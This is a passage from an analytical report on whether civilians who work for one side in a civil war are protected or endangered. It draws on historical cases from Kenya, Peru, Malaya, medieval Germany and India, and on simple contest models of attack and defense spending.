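Under the first limit, the more an informer harms the group that rules the village by helping its enemy, the less sure the group needs to be before it kills a suspect. This harm, the loss s, corresponds to what this report calls denial value. If the harm is twice as bad for the group as killing an innocent person, the group kills when it is more than one-third sure that it has the right person. If the harm is nine times as bad, the group needs to be only a little more than one-tenth sure, and up to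 nine in ten of the people it kills may be innocent. So when a few people secretly do very valuable work for a patron, their neighbors are in danger too.

The percentages shouldn't be taken literally. Under these equations, killings occur above 50% control only if the informer values helping the enemy more than his own life, which is hard to reconcile with Kalyvas's view that killing peaks where one side is dominant. The equations also simplify by treating accuracy as equal to control, when a group with half of the control may well identify far fewer than half of the informers.

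In the second part of the model, the two armed groups bargain over who controls the village. Kalyvas treats control as given, largely by military strength and terrain, but armed groups often agree to share it. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, a government militia ruled by day and the Viet Cong collected taxes at night, and each followed certain rules because the other could retaliate. Sharing lets both sides avoid a battle, but it also leaves control at a level where villagers inform and the group in charge kills them for it. Kikuta and colleagues show that this group accepts sharing only if it expects killing civilians to work better than fighting for full control, and otherwise fights.

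If the model is right, studies like the one in Greece probably exaggerate how much shared control causes killing. Armed groups would tend to share the villages where they expected killing to be effective, so those villages would have been more dangerous anyway. In the model, a ceasefire may also be bad for collaborators, because it keeps both sides in the village and removes the option of fighting. The paper cites a study of Colombia in which a ceasefire reduced battles but may have left armed groups free to kill civilians. For simplicity, the model leaves out killings by the second group, although people in a real village with two rulers have to fear both.

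### When villagers take up arms for the government

In many civil wars, governments recruit villagers to guard their own villages. These guards are auxiliaries in this report's sense, and their job makes them conspicuous. In *Civilianizing Civil Conflict*, Clayton and Thomson (2016) classified 50 of the 331 pro-government militias active between 1981 and 2007 as civilian defense forces. The members of these forces were mainly civilians, stayed in their home area and had a defensive role, which could include informing on insurgents. Clayton and Thomson then compared how many civilians governments and rebels each deliberately killed between 1989 and 2005, in years of conflict with and without such a force. Their data cover 529 country-years for governments and 820 yearly observations of 203 rebel groups.

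When the government had a civilian defense force, the predicted number of civilians it killed in a typical conflict fell from 66 to 22 a year, assuming it had killed civilians the year before. For a rebel group that had killed civilians the year before, the predicted number rose from 63 to 153. With one rebel group, the total would rise from 129 to 175, and with several it would rise further.

That sum is weak evidence because it combines two separate models with wide margins of error. Based on the standard errors that Clayton and Thomson report, government killings could have fallen by anywhere from about 27% to 86%, and rebel killings could have risen by about 36% to 360%. Within those ranges, the militias could have saved lives overall or led to many more deaths. The evidence for each effect is much stronger than the evidence about which is larger.

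The study also counts killings across a whole country, so it can't show whether the rebels attacked the villages with guards or went to easier targets elsewhere. Clayton and Thomson explain the fall in government killings by saying that local guards know who the insurgents are, so the army no longer has to guess. On that explanation, the army makes fewer mistakes but may care no more about the villagers than before, so the fall isn't quite a protection effect as this report defines it.

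Governments may arm villagers where rebels are already attacking them, in which case the militias would be a result of the violence rather than a cause. Clayton and Thomson control for whether the same side had killed civilians the previous year and for how intense the fighting was. They also match years with a militia to similar years without one, which leaves 189 pairs for governments and 266 for rebel groups, and the results hold. But matching can only account for measured differences. In about 85% of the conflicts in the rebel data, a militia was either always present or never present, so the study mostly compares different wars and provides much less evidence about what changed within a war when a militia appeared.

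Rebels kill more civilians in wars with militias, but the government kills fewer. This is some evidence against the objection that militias simply appear in the worst wars, where both sides should kill more. Informal militias, which governments often use for work they want to deny, are associated with more killing by the government and less by rebels. A more specific bias could still produce the whole pattern. A government that wants villagers' support may both arm them and restrain its own troops, and it may do this mainly where rebels have already begun attacking the population.

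Clayton and Thomson look more closely at Anbar, where Sunni tribes that had supported the insurgency changed sides. American forces backed them from September 2006 and later paid each militiaman $300 a month. Coalition forces killed an average of 32 civilians a month in the province before that September and about four a month in the second half of 2007. But insurgents killed 637 civilians in 195 incidents in the year after the change, the deadliest year for civilians in Anbar.

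Insurgent attacks in Anbar began to increase in 2005, after some tribes had started to defect but before the militias had American backing. This suggests the insurgents were reacting more to the defections than to the militias. The Americans also sent more troops in 2007, so it is hard to credit the militias with all of the improvement in their own record.

Agbiboa found the same two effects in Nigeria, where the civilian task force that fights the jihadist group Boko Haram can reduce the army's violence against civilians and increase the insurgents'. He adds that such militias tend to become a danger to their own communities. Buba and colleagues found that the outcome depended on who had started the militia. Communities with strong leaders and close social ties formed their own militias, kept control of them and were better protected from the rebels. Where state forces imposed a militia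 on a weaker community, it was ineffective. Comparisons of villages with and without guards may therefore partly reflect how well organized the villages already were. A patron that forces a village to provide guards may expose it to more attacks without giving it much protection.

### Kikuyu loyalists and the attack at Lari

Britain declared an emergency in its colony of Kenya in October 1952 to suppress Mau Mau, an armed movement for land and freedom among the Kikuyu and the neighboring Embu and Meru. Perhaps 90% of the local population had taken an oath to support it. Africans who sided with the government were called loyalists, and their militia was the Home Guard, which had 3,000 men in Central Province at the end of November 1952. The British then began encouraging recruitment, and by two months later the Home Guard there had about 7,600 men.

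Mau Mau killed far more Kikuyu loyalists than Europeans. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Fighting the Mau Mau by Huw Bennett* gives an estimate of 32 European civilians and several thousand Kikuyu loyalists killed. Branch (2007), in *The Enemy Within*, mentions only hundreds of African victims, but the difference is large on either count. A Mau Mau activist captured in March 1954 told his interrogators that the Home Guards, not the Europeans, were the main enemy.

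Lari, a farming settlement north-west of Nairobi, had one of the first Home Guard units in its district, with about a hundred men. *Death at Lari* (Anderson 2005) describes the attack there on 26 March 1953. Just after eight in the evening, the patrol went to investigate a report of a body three miles away. They found a loyalist's mutilated remains nailed to a tree beside a busy path. An hour later, they looked back and saw fires in the direction of their homes. While the guards were away, five or six gangs of about a hundred people each had surrounded the homesteads they had chosen. They tied ropes around the huts to keep the doors shut, set fire to the thatch and cut down anyone who climbed out of a window. By ten o'clock, about 120 people, most of them women and children, were dead or badly injured in fifteen homesteads.

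The attackers chose their targets carefully, although newspapers presented the attack as indiscriminate slaughter. All the victims belonged to the families of chiefs, former chiefs, headmen, councillors and prominent Home Guards. The attackers spared ordinary guardsmen's families and the wealthy men's poorer clients. The attack falls between selective and indiscriminate violence because they picked each household for what its head had done and then tried to kill everyone in it.

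The attackers had lured the hundred guardsmen away, so stopping the patrols was probably not their main aim. The choice of families fits punishment better. It also fits deterrence, because sparing ordinary members left them a reason to quit. But the victims weren't being punished only for patronage. Many people at Lari had come there after the government evicted them from Tigoni, and poorer families had lost land in the move. The main victim, the former chief Luka Wakahangare, had been the influence behind the resettlement and was the richest man in the area. According to South African History Online, Luka's first wife said that people hated the Lari families for refusing the Mau Mau oath. In a later book, Branch too rejects the idea that the attack was senseless, according to MR Online's review.

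The order of events at Lari also supports the view that militias form where people are already in danger. The serving chief, Makimei, had helped officials break a strike in 1947 and was receiving death threats before the emergency began. Attackers killed his friend Waruhiu, a senior chief, in October 1952. Makimei and Luka raised guards because they expected to be next. The Home Guard may have made them bigger targets, but they were already at risk because they had been useful to the colonial government for years.

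In the hours after the massacre, Home Guards and police committed a second one, killing people in the area whom they suspected of supporting Mau Mau. Nobody kept a proper count, but later estimates run into the hundreds. South African History Online says the British operation left thousands of Kikuyu dead, which is hard to believe of Lari alone. A poor family at Lari that had never worked for the government, and that Mau Mau had left alone, could therefore have its sons killed by government forces within days. The authorities also prosecuted 309 people for the original attack and hanged 71.

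The attack seems to have failed as a deterrent. The deaths of so many women and children shocked even Mau Mau supporters, some of whom called it a mistake or blamed the British. According to The New York Review of Books, Home Guards came to believe that a Mau Mau victory would mean the extermination of themselves and their families. Men who believed this had no reason to think that leaving the militia would save their families.

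Between April and August 1953, Mau Mau fighters tried to destroy the Home Guard, especially in the Fort Hall district. Branch argues that loyalists threatened the supply of recruits, money and food from the villages, so the main motive here was probably to stop their work. Many of the targets hadn't chosen the job. In one part of Fort Hall, up to 30% of the Home Guard were conscripts, and service compromised them so thoroughly that leaving was no longer practical. Others joined because of the violence, like Kariuki Kiruma, who became a guard after Mau Mau killed his brother.

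Loyalists were safer from the government than their neighbors. During the emergency, the British detained at least tens of thousands of people, with historians' estimates as high as 320,000, and moved much of Central Province's population into fortified villages. The Los Angeles Review of Books puts the number killed at up to 30,000. A Kikuyu who joined the Home Guard therefore reduced one serious risk but increased another, in the same directions as Clayton and Thomson's figures. For a prominent loyalist, the increase was probably larger than the reduction in early 1953, when the area had few troops and a badly organized militia, but probably not by 1955.

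The rewards also came late. In November 1954 Francis Gatheru, a loyalist, wrote to a newspaper that Mau Mau had promised land and freedom but brought the opposite. By then, the government was holding tens of thousands of suspected Mau Mau supporters, while loyalists could enlarge their farms and grow cash crops. The government then redrew farm boundaries while many of the loyalists' opponents were still in detention, and in 1957 it let Kikuyu, Embu and Meru vote only if they had a certificate of loyalty. Leading loyalists remained powerful in their districts long after independence. Poorer loyalists did less well, and thousands were still landless when the fighting ended.

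Branch finds that the number of loyalists grew sharply from late 1954, once Mau Mau was clearly losing. Many of those who gained from loyalism had therefore joined after the worst of the danger, and some had helped Mau Mau earlier. Judging the choice to become a loyalist by how loyalists were living in 1960 would count many people who never faced the risks of 1953 and leave out the families who died at Lari.

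### Peru's peasant patrols

In Peru, too, peasants seem to have been most exposed to attack before much of their protection arrived. During the 1980s, peasants in the Andes formed patrols against Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, some on their own initiative and some under pressure from the army. In April 1983, after villagers had killed one of its local commanders, Shining Path murdered 69 people in and around the town of Lucanamarca. The government did not legally recognize the patrols or begin distributing shotguns on a large scale until the early 1990s.

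Zech (2016), in *Between Two Fires*, judges that these self-defense forces played a crucial role in defeating the insurgency, and their communities benefited from its defeat. But the police captured Shining Path's leader in 1992, around the time the patrols were growing and getting better weapons, so it is hard to say how much of the later safety came from the patrols. Zech also found that some communities organized while others in similar situations did not, depending partly on their institutions and on the stories they told about violence. A village without a patrol therefore might not have fared as well as a neighbor that had one, even if it had formed its own, particularly in 1983, when it would have faced Shining Path with few or no guns.

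## Does a patron's protection keep up with the danger its patronage brings?

Delivering shotguns to Peru's patrols earlier would probably have saved lives, but it might also have brought bigger attacks. A small model helps work out whether a patron's spending on guards keeps up with its rival's spending on attacks as a population becomes more valuable.

### A contest over one village

Suppose a village's work is worth v to an army, which is the patron's stake. Stopping that work is worth βv to the army's enemy, so β is the ratio of denial value to stake. If the enemy would gain half of what the army would lose, β is 0.5. To open an attack, the enemy first has to pay a fixed cost F, for instance to scout the area and bring in fighters. The two sides then choose their spending at the same moment. The enemy spends a on the attack, the army spends d on defense, and the army loses the village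 with probability

a/(a + d)

Here, an army loses a village when the enemy kills its people, captures them or drives them away. The chance of losing it equals the enemy's share of the two sides' total spending, so it is one-half if both spend the same and two-thirds if the enemy spends twice as much as the army. The economist Gordon Tullock used this kind of formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win a prize such as a government license.

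Each side keeps spending until another unit would bring in less than it costs. The enemy's expected gain, after paying for the attack, is βv × a/(a + d) − a. That is highest when

βv × d/(a + d)² = 1

The army wants to keep its expected loss plus its spending, v × a/(a + d) + d, as low as possible, which happens when

v × a/(a + d)² = 1

Dividing the first equation by the second gives a = βd. The chance that the army loses the village is therefore

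a/(a + d) = β/(1 + β)

The odds do not depend on v, the value of the village's work, because doubling v doubles what each side spends. Total spending is βv/(1 + β), so the amount of fighting grows in proportion to v.

However, the village's value, v, does affect whether the enemy attacks at all. The enemy attacks only if its expected gain before the fixed cost, vβ³/(1 + β)², is more than that cost, F. If F is 1, a village is worth attacking once its value exceeds 18 when β is 0.5, or 4 when β is 1.

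The table below uses invented numbers. F is 1, and the chance that the army itself destroys the village falls from 20% to 5% as the value of the work rises from 10 to 20. The total risk combines the two dangers as if they were independent.

| β | Value of the work | Does the enemy attack? | Chance of loss to the enemy | Total risk | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | No | 0% | 20% | 0 |
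| 0.5 | 20 | Yes | 33% | 37% | 6.7 |
| 1 | 10 | Yes | 50% | 60% | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | Yes | 50% | 52.5% | 10 |

When β is 0.5, becoming more useful nearly doubles the villagers' risk, because they are now worth attacking. When β is 1, the enemy was already attacking, so the villagers benefit from the army's better treatment, although there is twice as much fighting around them. The harm comes from crossing the threshold at which the enemy starts to attack. If the danger from the army falls steadily as the villagers' value rises, the total risk for a village with a β of 0.5 jumps from 8% just below a value of 18 to 39% just above it. People who are already targets should therefore want to become more valuable to their patron, but people who aren't yet targets may be better off staying as they are.

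So far, the stake and the denial value have moved together. Now suppose the district's work is worth 10 to the army and stopping it is worth 10 to the enemy, and the army then finds other workers who can do most of it. The army's stake drops to 2, but the enemy would still gain 10, perhaps because an attack would frighten other villages out of working for the army. The chance of loss rises from 50% to 83%, even though both sides spend less. The enemy cuts its spending on the attack from 2.5 to 1.4, but the army cuts its spending on defense much further, from 2.5 to about 0.3.

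If instead only the army's stake rises from 10 to 20, the chance of loss falls to one-third and the enemy spends slightly less. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti 1999) describes the general pattern. Either side tries harder when it comes to value the prize more, and its opponent then tries less hard if it is the underdog but harder if it is the favorite. A client population is therefore safest if its patron would badly miss its work and the rival would gain little from stopping it, though such work is probably scarce in a two-sided war.

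### Guards who come early, late or not at all

In this contest, the army sends guards only after the enemy has committed to an attack. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, compare that kind of timing with a sequence in which the defender acts first and the attacker sees the defenses. They show that the defender generally does at least as well by going first, since it could always choose the same defenses it would have chosen under the other timing.

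For the invented village, going first makes an enormous difference. If guards worth d are already in place, the most the enemy can expect to gain from an attack, before the fixed cost, is

(√(βv) − √d)²

The army can prevent the attack by spending enough to bring this down to F. When β is 0.5 and the work is worth 20, that takes about 4.7, only slightly more than the 4.4 the army would spend on defense after an attack began. This lowers the villagers' total risk from 37% to 5%. When β is 1, prevention costs about 12, which is still less than the army's combined spending and expected losses of 15 in a fight.

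Most of the danger in the table therefore comes from guards arriving too late. Real armies are often late because they have other places to defend and may not know which villages matter until somebody attacks one. The enemy must also believe the guards will stay. If a company may leave next month, the enemy has a reason to wait, though not necessarily to give up.

Going first also serves the patron's interests, which can differ from the population's. When the army's stake is 2 and the enemy stands to gain 10, preventing the attack would take more than the village is worth to the army. The army does best by posting a token guard worth 0.1, and the enemy then succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 83% if the two sides choose at the same time. Going first therefore leaves the army slightly better off but the villagers worse off.

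Zhuang and Bier also find that the first guards at a target can draw a bigger attack, because the attacker may increase its effort to make up for them. It gives up only when the defenses become strong enough. In their worked example, the first guards draw a bigger attack only at targets worth more than four times the minimum that would interest the attacker. The contest has a similar pattern. If the enemy stands to gain 20, its spending rises until the defenses reach 5 and then falls. The chance of losing the village falls throughout as the defenses grow, so an increase in attacks after guards arrive doesn't prove that the guards have made people less safe. An increase in deaths, like the one in wars with civilian defense forces, is stronger evidence that they have.

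A patron may not have enough guards. In the village with a β of 1, the army would double its defense from 2.5 to 5 as the work became twice as valuable. If the army has no more troops to send, the chance of loss to the enemy rises from 50% to 65%, and the total risk rises from 60% to 66% instead of falling. This may describe Kenya in early 1953, when loyalists were already valuable to the British but the area had few soldiers.

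The formula also overstates defenders' chances by treating attack and defense as equally effective, when raiders can choose which night to attack and guards have to be ready every night. If each unit spent on attack does as much as three units spent on defense, the chance of loss becomes 3β/(1 + 3β). When β is 0.5, that raises the chance of loss from 33% to 60%. The value of the work still doesn't affect it.

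### Guarding one village exposes another

Patrons usually have many populations to protect. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender that has to divide its resources among several places before an attacker picks one. The attacker can see the defenses, but the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each place. Bier's 2005 report of the same title explains what the model means in practice.

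The main difference from the contest over one village is that guards can divert an attack to another village. Suppose an enemy would gain 10 from destroying one village and 6 from destroying another, and can raid only one. A raid on an unguarded village always succeeds, and each platoon posted in a village cuts the chance of success there by 10 percentage points. If the army puts three platoons in the first village, a raid there is still worth 7 to the enemy, so it leaves the unguarded second village alone. If the army puts five there, a raid is worth only 5, so the enemy destroys the second village instead.

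In Bier's model, the defender sometimes prefers to leave a valuable target more vulnerable than it needs to be, even if extra protection would cost nothing, because the protection would push attacks toward something worse. The defender may also leave the less valuable places undefended, especially if its budget is small and the places differ widely in value.

Bier regards this as good policy and criticizes American security grants that gave a state like Wyoming more money per person than New York. But she also quotes the observation that officials in small states talk about their citizens' right to the same protection as everyone else. The model omits this claim to equal protection because it adds up the defender's losses regardless of who bears them. A patron that follows the advice may protect its own interests well while a moderately useful village, next to a very useful one, suffers the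 attack.

If there are a thousand villages of equal value and the enemy can raid only one, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the target, and guarding any of them may take more resources than it saves. In Bier's model, the best policy is then to guard none. People who do common, easily replaced work may therefore get no protection, but an enemy also has little reason to single them out. People who stand out to the enemy but don't matter enough to the patron to be protected are much worse off.

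If each village arranges its own defense, every village that raises a guard makes its neighbors more attractive targets, so they raise guards too. Bier calls this a security race, in which defenders spend more in total than a single planner would and much of the spending only moves the danger to other villages. This could explain how a patrol can protect its own village while total killings by rebels stay the same or rise. The race is less wasteful if attacks use up a lot of the attacker's resources, because enough guards may then deter it from attacking at all.

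Hausken, in another paper called *Choosing what to protect*, points out that Bier and her co-authors leave out how much effort the attacker makes. Their attacker chooses where to strike but can't send more men against a better-guarded target. The contest model allows for bigger attacks but has only one target. A real patron faces attackers who can both choose their target and send more men, so the two kinds of model are better read together.

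Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyzes a similar choice in four settings. In the simplest, resources spent on one site do not protect the others. In another, the defender can also spend on border defense, intelligence or operations against the attackers, which protect every site if they succeed. This shared protection may be the only kind available to a client population too unimportant to get its own guards. It brings its own danger, because intelligence often comes from local informers, and the rival has good reason to kill them.

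An enemy that doesn't know which workers matter can also find out by watching where the army posts its soldiers. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell 2007) examines the dilemma of a defender who knows that a site is vulnerable and may reveal this by spending more there. Bier suggests that such a defender might keep its defenses secret or guard decoys. She adds that some attackers prefer well-guarded targets because success there brings more publicity.

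Guards have to be visible to deter anyone, but by posting them a patron risks identifying the people it depends on. If it hides its dependence instead, it loses the deterrence. Secrecy probably suits a few engineers living in a large town, but it would not work for a village whose whole population walks to the same mine every morning.

### Revenge, bystanders and retaliation

The contest also assumes that the enemy wants only to stop useful work. Suppose it also wants revenge on the villagers for having served the army, and that revenge is worth 10 to it regardless of the value of their work. In the invented example with a β of 0.5, the enemy now attacks whether the work is worth 10 or 20, and the total risk is 68% at 10 and 52.5% at 20. Becoming more useful therefore reduces the danger, whereas it increased the danger when the enemy did not want revenge. The enemy already has a reason to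 attack the villagers, so they are safer if their work is valuable enough for the army to defend them.

This holds only if the enemy hates a cook about as much as a commander, which wasn't true of the attackers at Lari. It also holds only while the army is there to pay for the defense.

Bystanders fare worse in the contest than the client population does. When β is 1 and the work doubles in value, total spending on the fight rises from 5 to 10. Suppose each unit of spending kills 1% of the bystanders in the district. Whichever side wins, they lose 5% of their number before the doubling and 10% after, and the army doesn't treat them any better in return. If each unit also killed 3% of the villagers, those deaths would cancel the villagers' own gain.

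A patron can try to avoid the fight by threatening to retaliate, but to keep up with the danger, the threat has to grow as the population becomes more useful. Bier includes expected retaliation in the attacker's opportunity cost, which is what the attacker gives up by attacking. In the contest, this works like a higher F. When β is 1, an attack brings the enemy 2.5 if the village's work is worth 10, and 5 if it is worth 20. A threat that raises F from 1 to 3 therefore protects the less valuable village but not the more valuable one.

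A threat can cover many villages at once, and Bier thinks that raising an attacker's costs may work better than guarding when there are too many targets to defend. But she also finds that a defender has less reason to pay for guards once attacks look unlikely. A population protected mainly by a threat may therefore have few guards if the threat fails.

Guerrillas are also hard to punish, and retaliation may fall on their neighbors instead, as it did in Belarus. For people in the district, this kind of protection can be as dangerous as the attacks it is supposed to prevent.

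### Malaya's New Villages

In British-ruled Malaya, the authorities moved people behind wire fences, partly in the name of protecting them. The Malayan Communist Party began an armed revolt in 1948, and the British declared an emergency that lasted until 1960. According to EHM's *The Emergency 1948–1960 Malayan Communist Party Strategies*, Malaya's tin and rubber earned up to a third of the dollars of the Sterling Area, the group of countries that kept their trade balances in London. The estate and mine workers were a client population in which Britain had a large stake.

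The insurgents depended on a different population, the many rural Chinese who lived at the edge of the jungle without legal title to their land. Some of them supplied the fighters with food and information, willingly or not. In 1948 and 1949 the security forces treated these squatters as suspects. They burned huts, shot some people who ran from patrols and, in December 1948, killed most of the unarmed men of a settlement near Batang Kali. In 1949 they detained the people of 16 rural areas en masse.

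From June 1950, the government moved squatters and other rural people on a much larger scale, under a plan by Lieutenant-General Sir Harold Briggs. By 1954 it had moved more than 560,000 people to the settlements later called New Villages. The authorities also regrouped a similar number of estate and mine workers in housing that was easier to defend. COTCA's *The Malayan Emergency (1948–1960)* notes that some of them ended up closer to their work.

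The two groups came under similar controls for different reasons. The government was guarding workers whose labor it needed. Britain dealt with the squatters mainly as a rival of the insurgents they worked for, and it wanted to stop that work. It could do this by moving the squatters, which was better than shooting them.

The removals were still harsh. BiblioAsia's *Civilians in the Crossfire* records that the authorities gave no warning, because they feared people would escape into the jungle, and that operations usually began before dawn. In one camp described by Aliran, a Malaysian publisher, residents lived behind two fences and under curfew from 7 p.m. to 5 a.m. Guards searched everyone who went out to work, and nobody could carry out medicine, uncooked rice or more than one cooked meal. These rules kept supplies from the insurgents, but they also made it hard for farmers to eat properly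 while working in their fields.

The protection was often poor. *Debating the Malayan Emergency* (2025) collects evidence that many early settlements flooded, had few water taps and lacked barbed wire. By the end of 1952, only 17 of the 180 New Villages that needed perimeter lighting had it. Home guards often carried batons because there weren't enough shotguns. Tan Cheng Lock, the president of the anti-communist Malayan Chinese Association, called the use of unarmed guards a farce.

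Resettlement also gave the insurgents a new reason to attack. The party expected to get less food once villagers had to smuggle everything out, so in August 1950 it issued a guide to resisting resettlement. Its fighters killed people who cooperated, sometimes in public, and called them "running dogs". Violent incidents peaked in 1951. Over the whole emergency, insurgents murdered around 300 members of the Malayan Chinese Association, many of whose officials worked in the New Villages.

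The insurgents seem to have become more violent because they were losing their supplies, not because rubber was worth more. After the Korean War began in June 1950, rubber prices quadrupled, and tin prices and the government's revenue doubled. The extra revenue paid for resettlement to go faster than anyone had planned, and this protection itself increased the danger. Violence would also rise in the contest, where both sides spend more as the work becomes more valuable, but protection couldn't cause the rise there because the enemy's possible gain is fixed before anyone spends on defense.

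In October 1951 the party told its forces to aim mainly at military targets and to do less damage to people's livelihoods, and incidents fell sharply in 1952. The historian Karl Hack gives much of the credit to resettlement, which he thinks was restricting the insurgents' supplies. *Debating the Malayan Emergency* sets out the opposing view, that the party had alienated villagers by slashing rubber trees, burning buses and killing people. Of nearly 250 insurgents who surrendered in 1950 and 1951, more than half cited dislike of the party's policies, and none cited hunger.

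The surrenders are only modest evidence against Hack, because fighters who surrender aren't typical and the party's leaders might have seen shortages coming. On Hack's account, resettlement made villagers safer by weakening the insurgents, while on his critics' account, villagers became safer because the insurgents had learned that killing them was a mistake. On either account, the wire and the guards did little to make villagers safer, since the insurgents changed their policy while many settlements were still badly defended.

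More than 10,500 people died in the emergency, about one in 500 of Malaya's population, and 6,711 of them were insurgents or their supporters. Almost one in ten people lived in a New Village at the peak, so a count of deaths alone would miss most of what the resettlement policy did to people. Without resettlement, the killing might have gone on for longer, or the government might have returned to the mass detentions of 1949, so some of the people it moved may have been better off.

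The New Villages gradually got schools, clinics and local elections, and by 1954 almost a third of them could raise local taxes. The government eventually took down the fences, and many of the settlements became ordinary towns. By the early 2000s more than 1.65 million people lived in them.

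## Are people safer when several powers want their services?

In the contest over a village, the enemy could gain only by stopping the villagers' work. In other conflicts, the enemy may want the work for itself. If two armies both need a blacksmith, each may pay him well to keep him from going over to the other. An army that expects to take his town next month has a reason to leave him alive. But if two armies keep taking the town from each other, each may strip his forge while it can, since next year's horseshoes will probably go to the enemy.

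Economists have found something like both patterns among religious minorities with a valuable trade, in medieval Germany and on the coasts of India.

### The emperor's Jews

In the 14th-century Holy Roman Empire, bishops, archbishops, dukes and self-governing cities held much of the power in practice. Jews were legally the emperor's property, and he could tax their moneylending, which made him their patron. Many local rulers wanted the same income.

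Finley and Koyama (2018), in *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, argue that these competing claims made the massacres during the Black Death worse. They compare the problem to overfishing. A lake's sole owner leaves enough fish to breed, but when many people fish the same lake, each takes what they can before the others do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Jewish community pays 10 a year in tax, and that a ruler who allows a massacre can take property worth 60. If he expects to collect all the tax for 20 years, he would give up 200 to gain 60. If he has to split the tax equally with a rival and expects to lose the town in five years, he would give up only 25, so he would profit from the massacre.

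To test the argument, Finley and Koyama read the entries on 340 Jewish communities in an encyclopedia of medieval Jewish settlements. Only 37 escaped violence between 1348 and 1350, so Finley and Koyama scored how severe it was. A community got 1 if nobody harmed it, 2 if the town expelled it, 3 if a few people died, 4 if attackers killed many, and 5 if they wiped it out.

Sixty-four communities counted as contested because they were in imperial free cities, which governed themselves, or at the seat of a bishop or archbishop. One point on the score is the difference between a few deaths and many. After adjustment for trade routes, earlier pogroms, the spread of the plague and other differences, the score was about 0.8 points higher in free cities than in the remaining communities, about 1.1 points higher at bishops' seats and about 1.2 points higher at archbishops' seats.

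Where the emperor, Charles IV, was too weak to protect Jews, he often sold or gave away his rights over them. He granted the archbishop of Trier the property and debts of the city's Jews in the event of a massacre, and a massacre followed. In Nuremberg he gave the city council a letter clearing it in advance of responsibility for any harm to the city's Jews. When the plague came, attackers drove them into a square and killed them all. Historians also note that many town councils had little or no share in the taxes on Jews. A community's safety therefore often depended on a power with little stake in it, because the power with the largest stake lacked the means to protect it.

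Charles did protect Jews in Bohemia, which he ruled directly. Communities in the lands of his family, the Luxembourgs, scored about half a point lower than others, although the estimate is imprecise.

The results are less clear about why contested communities suffered more. The abstract describes the comparison group as communities governed by the emperor, but the group also includes communities under dukes and other princes. Some of those princes, such as the Habsburgs, were the emperor's rivals. Violence in Habsburg lands scored about a point higher than elsewhere, even though the Habsburg duke had a reputation for defending Jews and tried to protect them during the plague. Finley and Koyama attribute this to the rivalry between the Habsburgs and the emperor's family. That may be right, but a duke in firm control of his own lands should have had the secure income that, in their theory,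 leads to protection.

Finley and Koyama also have no measure of how much each community lent, so they can't show that disputes over its income caused the violence. Self-government may instead have been dangerous because a free city had its own courts and officials. In Strasbourg and elsewhere, the authorities themselves condemned the Jews. Finley and Koyama calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter four to ten times as much as the measured ones to explain away their results. However, the calculation assumes that measured and unmeasured differences together account for only about a fifth of the variation in violence, which seems low.

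### Muslim traders in India's ports

Muslims dominated the sea trade between India and the Middle East for close to a thousand years, until the 17th century. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, compared the Indian ports that handled this trade with similar towns. Between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had broken the Muslim hold on shipping, the old ports were only about a fifth as prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims, and about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any religious riot. From 1950 to 1995 they were still about half as prone to riots as other towns. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than similar towns, so one would usually expect more violence there.

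Jha explains the difference with a model of a town where local people and outsiders can work, leave or attack one another. The outsiders have contacts elsewhere, so they can leave more easily. If an outsider makes the same goods as a powerful local, the local can attack him to take his property and may also drive away a competitor. But if the outsider sells something the local needs, driving him away makes it scarcer and more expensive. The first condition for lasting tolerance is therefore that the minority's services complement the majority's.

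The peace lasts only if the majority also can't easily copy the services or seize what makes them valuable. The sea trade met this condition because it depended on the pilgrimage to Mecca, which brought people from many countries to an enormous textile market. Hindus couldn't enter that market or build a rival of the same size. On land they could copy a long trade route one short stage at a time, but most sea routes can't be divided like this. In the data, only overseas trade left a legacy of peace.

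The last condition is that both groups share the gains. A small minority that controls an essential trade can charge high prices, and its profits then tempt people to rob it, as happened to Chinese traders in Southeast Asia. In the Indian ports, any Muslim, even a recent convert, could follow the pilgrim routes and start trading, so the traders undercut one another and their customers benefited. Some traders also paid for water projects and even Hindu temples.

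Some Hindu authorities made a special effort to attract Muslim traders. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked Somnath, a Hindu pilgrimage center on the coast of Gujarat, and killed many people. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple gave a large piece of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so he could settle in the neighboring port. They knew that a colony of traders would bring taxes and prosperity.

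Traders could also move away from rulers who treated them badly. The Bohras, a community of Muslim merchants, had their headquarters in the inland city of Ahmadabad, where they suffered religious persecution. Their leaders left around 1657, and the headquarters was in one of the old ports for 64% of the time between then and the First World War.

To check whether traders had simply chosen towns that were already tolerant, Jha looked at towns that became ports because they had natural harbors, which ships needed for shelter from Indian Ocean storms. These towns had similarly few riots. So did old ports that later silted up, while ports that became important only in modern times had no such advantage.

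Jha's riot data begin about two centuries after Muslims lost their advantage in trade. They show that something about the trading towns lasted, probably customs and organizations that grew up around the trade, but they don't directly measure how safe a Muslim merchant was in 1400. For that, he relies on witnesses such as a Muslim cleric who wrote in 1528 that rulers on the Malabar coast avoided all oppression of Muslims, although fewer than one in ten people there were Muslim.

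He also found that skilled Hindu and Muslim craftsmen in inland towns often competed for the patronage of the same rulers, and that towns with such crafts later had more riots. A group may become more valuable when several patrons compete for it, but groups that compete for one patron each have a reason to want the others gone.

Protection by a friendly ruler may also have done less to keep the peace in the long run than a town's own arrangements. Old ports that had spent a century less under Muslim rule were about eight percentage points less likely to have had a riot between 1850 and 1950. Jha suggests that Muslims without a ruler on their side had to rely more on local ways of keeping the peace. Resentment left by longer Muslim rule could equally explain the difference.

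### When Protestants began to lend

Outsiders may not remain the only people who can provide a service. In Germany, the Catholic ban on lending at interest had given Jews an advantage, but after the Reformation of 1517 Protestants allowed or at least tolerated such lending. They also promoted schooling, so more of them had the skills to run a bank. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, found that persecution of Jews then became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones.

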